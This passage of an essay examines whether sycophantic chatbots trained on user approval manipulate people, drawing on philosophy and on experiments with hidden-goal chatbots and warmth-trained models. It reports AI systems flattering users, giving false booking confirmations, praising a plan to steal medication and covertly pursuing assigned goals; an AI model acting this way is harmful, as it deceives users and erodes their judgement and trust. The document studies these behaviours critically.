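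Reply B has some of these features to a small degree. It does not make clear why it stresses what it does, and it may influence the user through their wish for approval. But people expect a little encouragement when they describe their hopes, so the reply is hardly surprising. On Cohen's view, the concept of manipulation is not precise enough to give a yes or no answer about whether the reply is manipulative.

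### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes an account that covers both trickery and pressure by looking at why the influencer chose a particular method. Someone acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

- they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
- they disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

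The father who keeps talking about his fear wants his daughter to cancel her trip, and he would use guilt whether or not it showed her a good reason to cancel. On Klenk's account, this counts as manipulation even if she notices it and even if he doesn't want her to reason badly. Klenk develops the account further in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which objects that Noggle mistakes a side effect of manipulation for its aim, because manipulators are usually content for people to reason well if that gets the result they want.

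The account works especially well for automated optimisation. In the 2024 article, Klenk considers someone who lets software test different versions of a website and automatically adopt whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a manipulative trick that the owner never thought of. The trickery account has difficulty with this case because the owner did not intend to trick anyone. But the owner wanted an effective design and did not care what made it effective. A company that releases whichever chatbot people rate highest and return to most is in a similar position, unless it also checks how the chatbot gets its ratings.

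Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference is a sign of indifference. For the café owner, reply A is a fair guess at what that aim would have produced, since it states the main risk, then the advantages, then two ways to reduce the risk. The comparison also helps with chatbots whose developers reward both accuracy and approval. Replies A and B contain the same facts, so a reward for correct facts cannot favour B. If the reward for approval led to reply B being chosen, that choice was indifferent to reasons, even if the developer cared a great deal about accuracy elsewhere.

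The company wants her to rate the reply highly and come back, not to open a café. Read strictly, Klenk's definition therefore applies to her approval and return visits, which the comforting reply encourages without showing her whether the advice was any good. Her extra confidence in the plan is an unintended by-product. The worry about optimising for satisfaction is mainly about that by-product, so even Klenk's account, which fits the training process best, fits the harm less well.

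Critics can also object that the account counts too much as manipulation. Parents get small children into their coats by making a game of it, and most sellers don't choose their methods to show buyers what reasons they have. Klenk accepts that both are manipulation but denies that manipulation is always bad. He is more concerned that the account might count every generative AI system as manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. If replies A and B are both manipulative merely because a language model produced them, calling reply B manipulative no longer helps to explain what is wrong with it.

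The opposite problem arises when a company makes its chatbot candid because candour brings users back. The company chooses replies that reveal reasons, but only to get more visits. Klenk says that influence is not manipulative if the influencer chose it because it reveals reasons. By that test, neither the company nor Gorin's would-be liar, who gave good advice because it was good, seems to be manipulative. To count the liar as manipulative, Klenk would have to require that influencers care about revealing reasons for its own sake, and few businesses could meet that standard.

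### How the accounts classify reply B

| Account | Is reply B manipulative? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, for most readers | Whether the reader could easily find out what shaped the emphasis |
| Bypassing reason | No | Nothing further, since she reads and weighs the facts |
| Subverting reason | For some readers | Whether the framing leads her away from the decision her own values support |
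| Trickery, by the influencer's ideals | Probably not | Whether anyone behind the reply thought the shortfall deserved more attention |
| Trickery, by objective ideals | Yes, if the shortfall deserves more weight | The merits of the plan and how nervous she ought to be |
| Pressure | No | Whether ignoring the reply would cost her anything |
| Indifference | Yes, if approval decided the wording | How the developer trained and selected the chatbot |

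The two firmest answers are both that reply B is not manipulative, and they come from the accounts that fit everyday flattery worst. Every answer that it is manipulative depends on facts that can't be learned from the reply's wording, such as what the reader knows, how risky her plan is or how the company chose the chatbot. Two people could therefore agree on a definition and still disagree about reply B because they guess differently about those facts.

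More evidence would help with some of these disagreements. Researchers can study whether users know how chatbots slant their replies, and could check a company's records to see whether ratings favoured a particular style. No experiment can decide whether manipulation has to be hidden, but in practice that may not matter much. Barnhill has argued more recently that, for many purposes in applied ethics, people can skip the definition, identify the feature that made someone call an influence manipulative, and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. In reply B, the feature is that a serious risk gets less emphasis than it could, possibly because readers prefer it that way.

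### Whether and why manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, so calling reply B manipulative does not settle whether it wrongs anyone. Allen Wood argues that words like "manipulation" are more useful if they refer to facts that give us reasons to condemn something. If the definition already includes the condemnation, calling something manipulative can't give us a reason to condemn it.

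Some manipulation also seems justified. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, her interrogator, tricks her into revealing where it is, he has manipulated her but was probably right to. Perhaps manipulation always counts against an action but can be outweighed, in which case Irving should still have preferred an honest method if he had one. Or perhaps manipulation is only presumed wrong, and some cases, such as a feint in football or a sad scene in a play, are not wrong at all. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. Cohen rejects even the presumption. He thinks that soothing someone's insecurities to keep a conversation smooth is manipulation, and that human relations depend on this sort of thing. By that standard, telling a café owner that it is normal to feel nervous is among the most innocent kinds of manipulation.

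**Harm** is the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong, when it is wrong. If reply B leads the owner to sign a lease she cannot afford, she has an obvious grievance, although she would have to show that the reply's emphasis led her to sign. If she takes out the loan and the café thrives, on this view she has no grievance. Few philosophers, if any, think harm is the full explanation. People argue about whether governments may nudge them, or subtly steer them towards better choices, and proving that the nudges benefit them does not settle the argument.

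Many philosophers appeal instead to **autonomy**, people's ability to run their own lives. Susser and colleagues regard the threat to autonomy as a deeper harm than any financial loss. Sarah Buss disputes the connection between manipulation and lost autonomy. She argues that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, and that autonomous people would not reject every kind of manipulation, since falling in love tends to involve a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that people with a distorted picture of their situation are less able to achieve their own aims. The café owner has all the facts, so this reply works in that case only if misplaced emphasis can distort a picture as false statements do. The example of the doctor who chose to mention the 10% who die suggests that it can.

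Sometimes manipulation supports people's own decisions. Suppose Tonya has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. He has helped her live as she had decided to, but it would still have been better to do it honestly. One explanation is that he undermined her autonomy briefly but strengthened it overall. Reply B might do the same for a café owner who settled on a sound plan months ago and has merely lost her nerve.

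A third explanation is **disrespect**. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", useful for their effects and not for what they justify. Immanuel Kant held that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, and Massimo Renzo applies this to manipulation. He argues that a manipulator takes over another person's ability to reason and makes it serve the manipulator's purposes. Even someone who manipulates you for your own good has imposed a purpose on you.

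This explains why the owner might resent reply B even after her café succeeds. She asked for an assessment and received, in part, whatever wording other people had liked. But disrespect is an attitude towards a person, and the company's staff never read her message. If the company disrespected her, it did so by deciding in advance how its chatbot would treat everyone, as an employer might show contempt for staff through a policy without having met any of them.

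Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship between two people, and those terms vary. An accountant who played down the shortfall to keep a client happy would be failing at the job, but a friend could say the same soothing things the night before the café opened without failing as a friend. A general-purpose chatbot is difficult to place because people use it sometimes for advice and sometimes for company. The owner's message, with its detailed plan and request for a verdict, reads more like one to an accountant.

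Sophie Gibert takes the most sceptical view, that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. It wrongs someone only by infringing some other right, so the café owner would need to say which right reply B had infringed. She could say the company broke its promise if it had promised her impartial advice. But if it had promised only a pleasant assistant, reply B might be poor advice without wronging her. Gibert's critics doubt that every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes some other right.

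## Whether a system that nobody meant to be manipulative can manipulate

Most philosophical examples of manipulation involve someone with an aim. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, and the father wants his daughter to stay at home. Reply B, the gently encouraging answer about the café, may have nobody with such an aim behind it. Public evidence does not show that any engineer told a chatbot to flatter, and the model may have no intentions at all. The reply's tone could come entirely from training and testing that kept whatever people rated highly.

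The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses to automated systems of this kind. One could conclude that manipulation never requires intent, or that these systems do not manipulate because they have no intent. Some philosophers think the systems manipulate in a looser sense, and others look for something in the systems or their designers that could take the place of intent.

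### Intention as a pattern in behaviour

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses manipulation that a system learns without its designers intending it. The paper describes incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four elements that a definition of manipulation might include. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the flattering version known inside OpenAI as HH, is a useful test of each element.

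A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. Carroll and colleagues make this more exact with a causal influence diagram, a chart of what the system can do, what its actions affect and what earns a reward. The system has an incentive to change a user's state of mind if a path leads from its reply, through that state of mind, to the reward. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, so there is a short path in which the reply pleases the user, the user presses the thumbs-up button and the system is rewarded.

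It is less clear that a reply also earns a higher rating by changing the user's judgement. If the café owner likes reply B partly because it makes her surer of her plan, training gives the chatbot an incentive to make people surer. If she would have rated the reply just as highly while still doubting the plan, training only gives the chatbot an incentive to please her, and any overconfidence is a side effect.

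After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues warn about a similar change in recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on sites like YouTube. Optimising for long-term measures may reduce clickbait, but it also gives a system more steps in which to shift a user's preferences gradually, and gradual shifts are harder to detect.

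Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They use the word without implying that the system has a mind, and they stress that designers remain responsible for it. One test they discuss, inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. HH had alternatives, since it could have written blunter replies. But companies normally use a thumbs-up in later training rather than showing it to the model during the conversation, and nobody has shown that HH predicted ratings as it wrote.

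Another test is whether a system adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change. The simulated booking assistant did something like this when it switched from giving false confirmations to talking users out of booking. However, it learned the new tactic through further training, which searched for whatever earned approval. The finished chatbot may only have had the habits that this search produced.

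HH's flattery was too regular to be an accident, yet there is no public evidence that the model planned it. Natural selection also produces traits that are neither accidental nor planned. Some butterflies have eyespots on their wings because the spots startle birds, although no butterfly planned them.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Users spotted HH's compliments within days, so the flattery itself was hardly covert. Fewer users would have known that other people's ratings had helped to produce it. Carroll and colleagues, like Klenk, leave open exactly what must be hidden. Surveys may not show how much people know, because asking whether a system tried to change their minds can prompt them to say yes.

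One definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. Without HH, a user might have had the previous version, a competitor's chatbot or no chatbot, and whether HH counts as harmful could depend on which. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, for example, a default chatbot helped people compared with no chatbot, but a more sycophantic version removed most of the benefit. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. That would work for someone who has tired of HH's praise, but not for someone who has come to believe it.

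HH therefore probably had the incentive and was partly covert, and it may well have done harm compared with the version before it. The case is weakest on intent. Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to leave intent out, because a system might then count as manipulative for a single harmful reply it produced while trying answers at random.

### What the company knew

The intention might instead belong to the company. People can also manipulate each other without consciously planning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents seem meant to make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how.

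OpenAI wanted people to come back to ChatGPT, so it had the kind of aim Baron describes. Whether it was reckless depends on what it knew. OpenAI released HH despite published research on sycophancy and its own testers' doubts, which looks careless, although it could say it misjudged ambiguous evidence.

OpenAI could no longer use that excuse in December, when Altman called for better use of user signals, because it knew by then that using them could produce flattery. But the company was not being reckless if it had good tests to support Altman's belief that it had dealt with the worst effects.

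*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) also looks outside the model for intention, arguing that an AI system can have an intention to manipulate based on its designer's. It suggests that foreseeable harm, the standard used for negligence, could matter where intention is hard to establish. It concedes that intention becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designer, as systems trained by deep learning can.

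Foreseeing a result is different from intending it. A dentist knows that an injection will hurt but does not intend the pain, and would happily use a painless one. Similarly, a company might keep using thumbs-up ratings, knowing that they encourage flattery, only because they contain useful information about mistakes. To tell whether the company intends the flattery, we can look at what it does when it has a way to reduce it. Meta, for example, decided not to use predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward. A company that rejected an easy fix like this because usage might fall would be relying on the flattery, and could hardly call it unintended.

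A company might learn on Monday that its metric rewards flattery and decide to leave the chatbot as it is. If manipulation depends on what the company knows and intends, though, a reply on Tuesday could be manipulative when the same reply on Sunday was not, even though both had the same effect on the café owner. The company's knowledge seems to matter more for how much we should blame it than for what happened to her.

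### Manipulation without intention

Some philosophers would therefore drop the requirement of intention. In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post about their work, they explain why simply deleting intention from the definition would go too far. They imagine someone who unintentionally triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This influence bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the person has not manipulated him.

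Klenk offers a way to exclude such accidents by applying the indifference account to the function of a means of influence instead of to anyone's intentions. Influence counts as manipulative if its function is something other than revealing reasons. For example, the function of a "watch next video" prompt is to keep people watching. Whatever triggered Daniel's desire had no such function, but the compliment in reply B does if training made such compliments more common because people approved of them.

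The same words could then be manipulative or not, depending on how the model learned to produce them. Carroll and colleagues point out that models can also learn manipulative language by imitating novels and other human writing. A compliment that the model had only copied would not have the function of winning approval. In the worked example, training on approval raised the share of flattering answers from 20% to 65%. So at least 45 in every 100 answers flatter because of this training, and up to 20 might have flattered anyway. Nobody can tell which kind a single flattering answer is, but a company could estimate the proportions by comparing the model before and after training.

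In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. A person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can make such injustice possible. On this view, the café owner could be a victim of manipulation even if we never find a manipulator, but she would need to show that reply B was unjust to her.

Klenk distinguishes two standards for judging a definition of manipulation. Under the narrower one, the definition should cover every case of manipulation and nothing else. Under the broader one, it also matters whether the definition is practical and whether using it has good effects, which could justify changing it to fit new cases. A definition that mentions intention is easy to apply when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages, because investigators can ask what the fraudster wanted.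 It is much less useful when software tests and adopts new ways of influencing people without a human choosing them.

Klenk is undecided about how much these practical considerations should count. He also doubts that asking users is enough to settle what manipulation is, since a chatbot might persuade them that hidden influence is legitimate.

### Side effects and negligence

A critic could accept everything above about training and still object to the word "manipulation". Food companies adjust recipes based on taste tests, and the recipe people like most may contain more sugar than is good for them. We might call the resulting weight gain a harmful side effect, or call the company negligent, without calling it manipulation. Applying the word to chatbots that nobody designed to mislead might also make it harder to single out companies that deceive people on purpose. *Strengthening the EU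 AI Act* (2023) keeps intent as one mark of manipulation for a similar reason, to separate purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation. But it defines intent much as Carroll and colleagues do, so a system could have intent without having a mind.

"Side effect" describes some consequences of training on approval better than others. A company could remove a true side effect without losing the approval it was training for. If removing flattery from a chatbot's replies lowered its ratings, the flattery was helping to earn those ratings and was not a side effect. Naveed and Fain found that people were less satisfied with a blunter, more accurate persona, which suggests that agreeableness may also help earn ratings, though their experiment could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of tone. The café owner's overconfidence is more likely to be a side effect, because she might have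 given the same rating without it.

Negligence may be compatible with manipulation. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons, so they can manipulate people unintentionally. This differs from ordinary negligence, which is a failure to take care to avoid harm. A company could check carefully that its chatbot leads nobody into bankruptcy while not caring whether its replies help people to judge their plans. If a user asks about a plan to open a café and the café thrives, the user has no loss to blame on negligence, but Klenk could still call the chatbot's reply manipulative.

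The choice of label also affects what evidence people look for. Those who think manipulation requires intention will want to see the company's internal messages. Those who think it depends on function will want to compare the chatbot before and after training, and those who see the problem as a harmful side effect will want to know what happened to users. The word "manipulation" may also attract more public attention and regulation than "side effect", which Klenk regards as a possible moral reason for using it. But the word could become less effective if people applied it to every chatbot.

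A company that knows its metric rewards replies that play down serious risks has a reason to change the metric, whether those replies are called manipulative or merely harmful. Its responsibility therefore does not depend entirely on the label, which matters most when there is no measurable harm.

### Definitions used in experiments

Several of the working definitions that researchers use to measure manipulation leave out intention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines it as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. To avoid referring to a model's mental states, the paper calls deception "strategic" if the tendency to deceive responds to particular rewards, incentives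 or instructions, and suggests a similar distinction for manipulation. It acknowledges that its definition of deception is broader than the ordinary one, which usually requires intent.

Two large experiments used more specific definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as influencing people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a classification of manipulation that centres on a system's covert pursuit of an objective that users have not agreed to and have no reason to suspect.

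| Definition | Does it cover reply B if nobody intended its tone? |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, if winning approval in training counts as a goal |
| *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* | Yes, if the reply persuades covertly by exploiting a weakness |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Probably not, because nothing was deliberate |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, if users have no reason to suspect that approval shaped the reply |

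The last condition is debatable. OpenAI has said publicly that it trains on thumbs-up ratings, and many Reddit users suspected that ChatGPT flattered them to keep them using it. But someone asking ChatGPT about a café may never have heard of this, and she would not learn it from the reply.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either read one-sided information cards or talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting participants to put more money into a risky fund. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, while in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

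Compared with the cards, the chatbot was most effective at changing beliefs and choices in finance and least effective in health. In the policy conversations, the researchers used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues from the framework in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. But the two versions often did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or actions. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change.

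The 8.8% figure is relevant to unintended manipulation because the researchers had specified the goal but not asked for manipulative methods, and the model sometimes used them anyway. It is hard to say that anyone "deliberately" circumvented people's reasoning in those replies, as the study's definition requires, so the cue count seems to cover more than that definition does. The count would still leave out most of what is suspect about reply B, because the eight cues include false urgency and pressure to conform but not flattery or playing down a risk. Only the remark that plenty of people have been glad they took the step comes close to any of the cues.

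PUPPET does list flattery and framing as manipulative tactics. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive, either beneficial or harmful (such as making the user more dependent on AI), and others had none. People rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

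Across all the groups, ratings moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief. The researchers scored the conversations with nine measures from existing systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.14. How manipulative a transcript looks may therefore be a poor indication of how much the conversation changed someone's beliefs.

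In both experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot its hidden goal in written instructions. A chatbot trained on approval has no such instructions, and any bias it has is spread through the model's weights. To study that case, researchers could train copies of one model with and without a reward for approval, and have people ask the copies for advice. If people's judgement afterwards differed depending on which copy they had asked, the reward would be the cause, whether or not anyone had intended the result.

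## How to tell flattery from honest warmth and useful reassurance

A developer who wants to remove flattery from a chatbot also has to decide what to keep, because frightened patients need comfort and some people who ask for feedback deserve praise. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* points out that empathetic and sycophantic replies use the same devices, such as validating and restating what someone feels, so readers can't tell them apart by wording alone. Philosophers encountered this difficulty with human flatterers long before chatbots existed.

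### The flatterer and the friend

In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a social virtue that resembles friendship. Surly people lack it and object to everything. Others praise everything, and Aristotle divides them into the obsequious, who want to be pleasant, and flatterers, who want money or some other advantage. The person with the virtue also likes to give pleasure, but will cause a little pain if going along with someone would bring that person disgrace or injury.

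A chatbot trained on approval fits neither of Aristotle's types exactly, because the company gains from the flattery and the model does not. In a talk announced by Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, the philosopher Cody Turner nevertheless calls AI sycophancy an Aristotelian vice. He thinks it is uniquely hard to cure because it is rooted in people's own bias towards validation. The term is useful in at least one way, because a vice is a settled tendency, which nobody can establish from a single reply.

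Around AD 100, the Greek writer Plutarch listed signs of a flatterer in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend"), which Frank Cole Babbitt translated in 1927. A friend offers help conditionally ("Yes, if I have the power, and if it can be accomplished"), while a flatterer just asks what you want. A flatterer also copies your tastes and works on your feelings, whereas a friend appeals to your reason and praises only what is excellent. Plutarch thought the clearest sign was how someone treats your other friends, because a true friend is glad that you have many.

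Adapting to the user is a weak sign of flattery in a chatbot because it often helps the user, for instance when the chatbot explains a tax form in simpler words. The sign about other friends is more useful. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues described people who drifted away from their friends because ChatGPT kept telling them that anyone trying to guide them differently was the problem.

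Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, compare flattery to bribery, with compliments in place of money. A bribe of 100 gold coins is worth 100 gold coins, but a flatterer's compliment is like counterfeit money. The flatterer would have said something just as pleasant even if it were false, so the hearer learns nothing from it even when it is true. They add that this also holds for flatterers who don't know why they flatter, which makes the analysis easier to apply to a language model.

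They also separate flattery from tact, which means leaving things unsaid to spare someone embarrassment. A chatbot could be excused as tactful for not mentioning that the café's proposed name is ugly, but hardly for playing down the shortfall in the owner's savings, since she had asked whether to go ahead.

Eylon and Heyd trace the danger of flattery to Plato's *Gorgias*, which compares it to pastry cooking passed off as medicine. Socrates says that if a cook and a doctor competed before a jury of children over who understood food, the doctor would starve. An A/B test that measures only satisfaction can similarly favour what pleases users over what is good for them.

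Thomas Aquinas was more lenient, and thought flattery was usually a slight sin because it mostly comes from a wish to please. He considered it grave if it led someone into sin, even unintentionally. By that standard, reply B's compliment is trivial, but the simulated therapist's praise for a plan to steal medication is serious.

Eylon and Heyd think a skilful flatterer who never exaggerates may be impossible to catch, and that the only people safe from flattery are those too suspicious to accept any compliment, even an honest one. If they are right, asking users to be more alert risks making them reject honest warmth too, and developers need tests of their own.

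### Four tests

We can try such tests on replies A and B, the blunter and the more encouraging answers about the café, but the case of a frightened patient is harder. His surgeon has told him that 98 of every 100 patients like him recover fully from his upcoming operation, but late at night he writes to a chatbot that he is sure he will die. It answers: "It makes sense to be frightened before an operation. But your odds are very good. Of every 100 patients like you, 98 recover fully." Like reply B, this answer offers comfort and emphasises the good news more than the bad, yet most people would call it honest.

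| Test | Reply A | Reply B | Reply to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it stay the same if the user had held the opposite view? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Is the confidence it creates warranted? | For most readers | For a reader who was too worried | Yes |
| Would the user endorse the wording on learning why the chatbot used it? | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Does it serve the user's aim or the usage figure when the two diverge? | One reply cannot show this | One reply cannot show this | One reply cannot show this |

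In the first test, the café owner would send the same plan but say she would rather keep her office job. Reply A could stay unchanged. A chatbot that wrote reply B to please her would probably begin with the shortfall and tell her that plenty of people are glad they kept their jobs. The facts about the café would be the same, so the change in emphasis could only have come from her wishes. This test can expose a slant that no fact-check would catch, and it doesn't require anyone to know whether the plan is good.

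But a chatbot that compliments everybody passes this test. To catch that, a tester must also make the plan worse while keeping the user's view the same. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that her plan is careful. If the chatbot praises 90% of careful plans and 30% of careless ones, its praise should raise her estimate to 75%. Her estimate should stay at 50% if the chatbot praises 90% of both.

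The reply to the patient fails the first test, but it shouldn't. If he had been certain that nothing could go wrong, a good reply would have mentioned the two patients in 100 and reminded him to follow the surgeon's instructions. Comfort should change with the fear it responds to. The test works for verdicts and factual claims, but when only the emphasis changes, it cannot distinguish correcting a mistaken fear from indulging a hope.

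The second test is whether the user ends up about as confident as the evidence justifies. It works well for the patient, because he has a figure to compare his fear with. Nobody has such a figure for the café, and the same reply can leave a rash reader overconfident and a timid one about right. Flattery can also pass this test by luck, since someone who tells every surgeon that she is outstanding will be right about the outstanding ones.

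Warranted replies can also do harm when repeated. On a Reddit forum studied by Noshin and colleagues, a user with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics whenever they asked, without question, and left them stuck in a cycle of worry. Someone who asks for their odds twenty times in one night probably needs a different kind of help.

For the third test, suppose the owner learns why the chatbot chose its wording. If reply A puts the shortfall first because it matters most to her decision, she would presumably approve. If reply B plays it down because earlier users liked such replies, she would probably want to see the version they liked less. But people may also have rewarded replies like the one to the patient because they found them comforting. The test would then count against reply B and also against the reply to the patient, which was good. Failing this test is therefore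 a reason to check the wording, which may turn out to be fine.

Flattery can also lead people to endorse being flattered, and that endorsement is then supposed to excuse the flattery. Eylon and Heyd quote George Bernard Shaw: "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." Someone who enjoys the attention may approve of the compliment even after learning why it was given.

The fourth test uses situations where the best answer would end the conversation or send the user elsewhere. An hour with an accountant might help the café owner most, and the patient might do better to ring the hospital or go to sleep. A chatbot that offers to go through the plan once more, or to keep talking until morning, favours usage over the user's needs. This test resembles Plutarch's sign about other friends. A company could measure it by counting how often its chatbot suggests asking someone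 else.

A chatbot that referred everybody to a professional would score perfectly but be useless. The user's aim may also be unclear. If the patient lives alone and wants company until he falls asleep, a long conversation helps him and also raises the metric.

### When people want validation

Some people don't want an assessment at all. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation from ChatGPT, and they argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely could be a mistake. A widow who writes about missing her husband, for example, hasn't asked for an assessment, and it would be strange to give her one.

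Much of this objection disappears if a chatbot can validate a feeling without agreeing with a belief. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who has just been humiliated for insisting that the Earth is flat. A chatbot can be kind about the humiliation and still say that the Earth is round. The two are harder to separate when the feeling depends on the belief. If someone is furious with a colleague for sabotage that may never have happened, sympathy for the fury can sound like agreement that the sabotage took place.

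Constant validation may also deprive people of useful discomfort. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, a researcher named Perry says of the friction in advice from real people that "we learn from it". That doesn't mean every conversation needs friction. An adult is entitled to an evening of agreement if she wants one and understands what she is getting, at least while the agreement isn't about how she should treat somebody else.

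Encouragement can be therapeutic as well. In *In Praise of Folly*, Erasmus has Folly commend flattery because it comforts the sad and cheers the sick. It can even make itself true. Say that a student's chance of passing an exam is 40% if she is sure she will fail and 70% if she is sure she will pass, and rises steadily in between:

chance of passing = 0.4 + 0.3 × confidence

Her confidence matches her real chance at 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. A chatbot that raises her confidence from 20% to 57% has told her nothing false, because believing the forecast makes it correct. If it persuades her that she has a 90% chance, her real chance rises to 67%, ten percentage points higher than before, but her belief is false.

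That might be worthwhile for an exam she has to sit anyway, but it is less so for the café, where confidence affects whether she takes the risk at all. Confidence may help her win over a bank or a first customer, but her savings will still run out after eight months.

Politeness varies between cultures, so a compliment that sounds fawning in one place may be ordinary good manners in another. Eylon and Heyd accept that social convention sets the limits of flattery, and they don't require mere politeness to be true. A reader who takes "What a wonderful question" as a polite formula isn't misled by it. But one chatbot serves people with very different conventions, and some will take the formula as a judgement. A developer could test the effect of the wording by asking readers in several countries what they thought the main risk of the café plan was. If they name the shortfall equally often after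 both replies, the softer wording hasn't hidden it from them, though they might still weigh it differently.

The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. If users keep preferring replies like B, a company that gives them replies like A seems to be deciding that it knows better than they do. Part of the answer is that the café owner expressed a preference when she asked whether to go ahead, and other people's thumbs-up is weak evidence of what she wanted. A company could also give encouragement to users who ask for it. But some users would choose the softer emphasis even if they fully understood its effects. Refusing them would be paternalistic, and would have to be justified by harm to them or to others.

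Finally, users may ignore a cold assistant, or leave it for a warmer one that gives worse advice. People in Naveed and Fain's experiment were less satisfied with the accurate but blunt persona. The obvious solution is a chatbot that is both warm and accurate, and researchers have tested how easily developers can build one.

### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models (GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Mistral model and a Qwen model) on the rewritten replies.

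The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with correct answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increases given in the paper's summary, 10 to 30 points, are larger than any of these averages.

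*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, gives an example. Most models describe the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack as a hoax, but a warmer one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

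| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sad users with mistaken beliefs are among the hardest to word a correction for, and perhaps among those who most need one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this trade-off between warmth and correctness from human conversation, in which people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, or from raters who reward warmth more.

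Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the additional errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Simply telling a model to be warm also caused errors, though fewer and less consistently.

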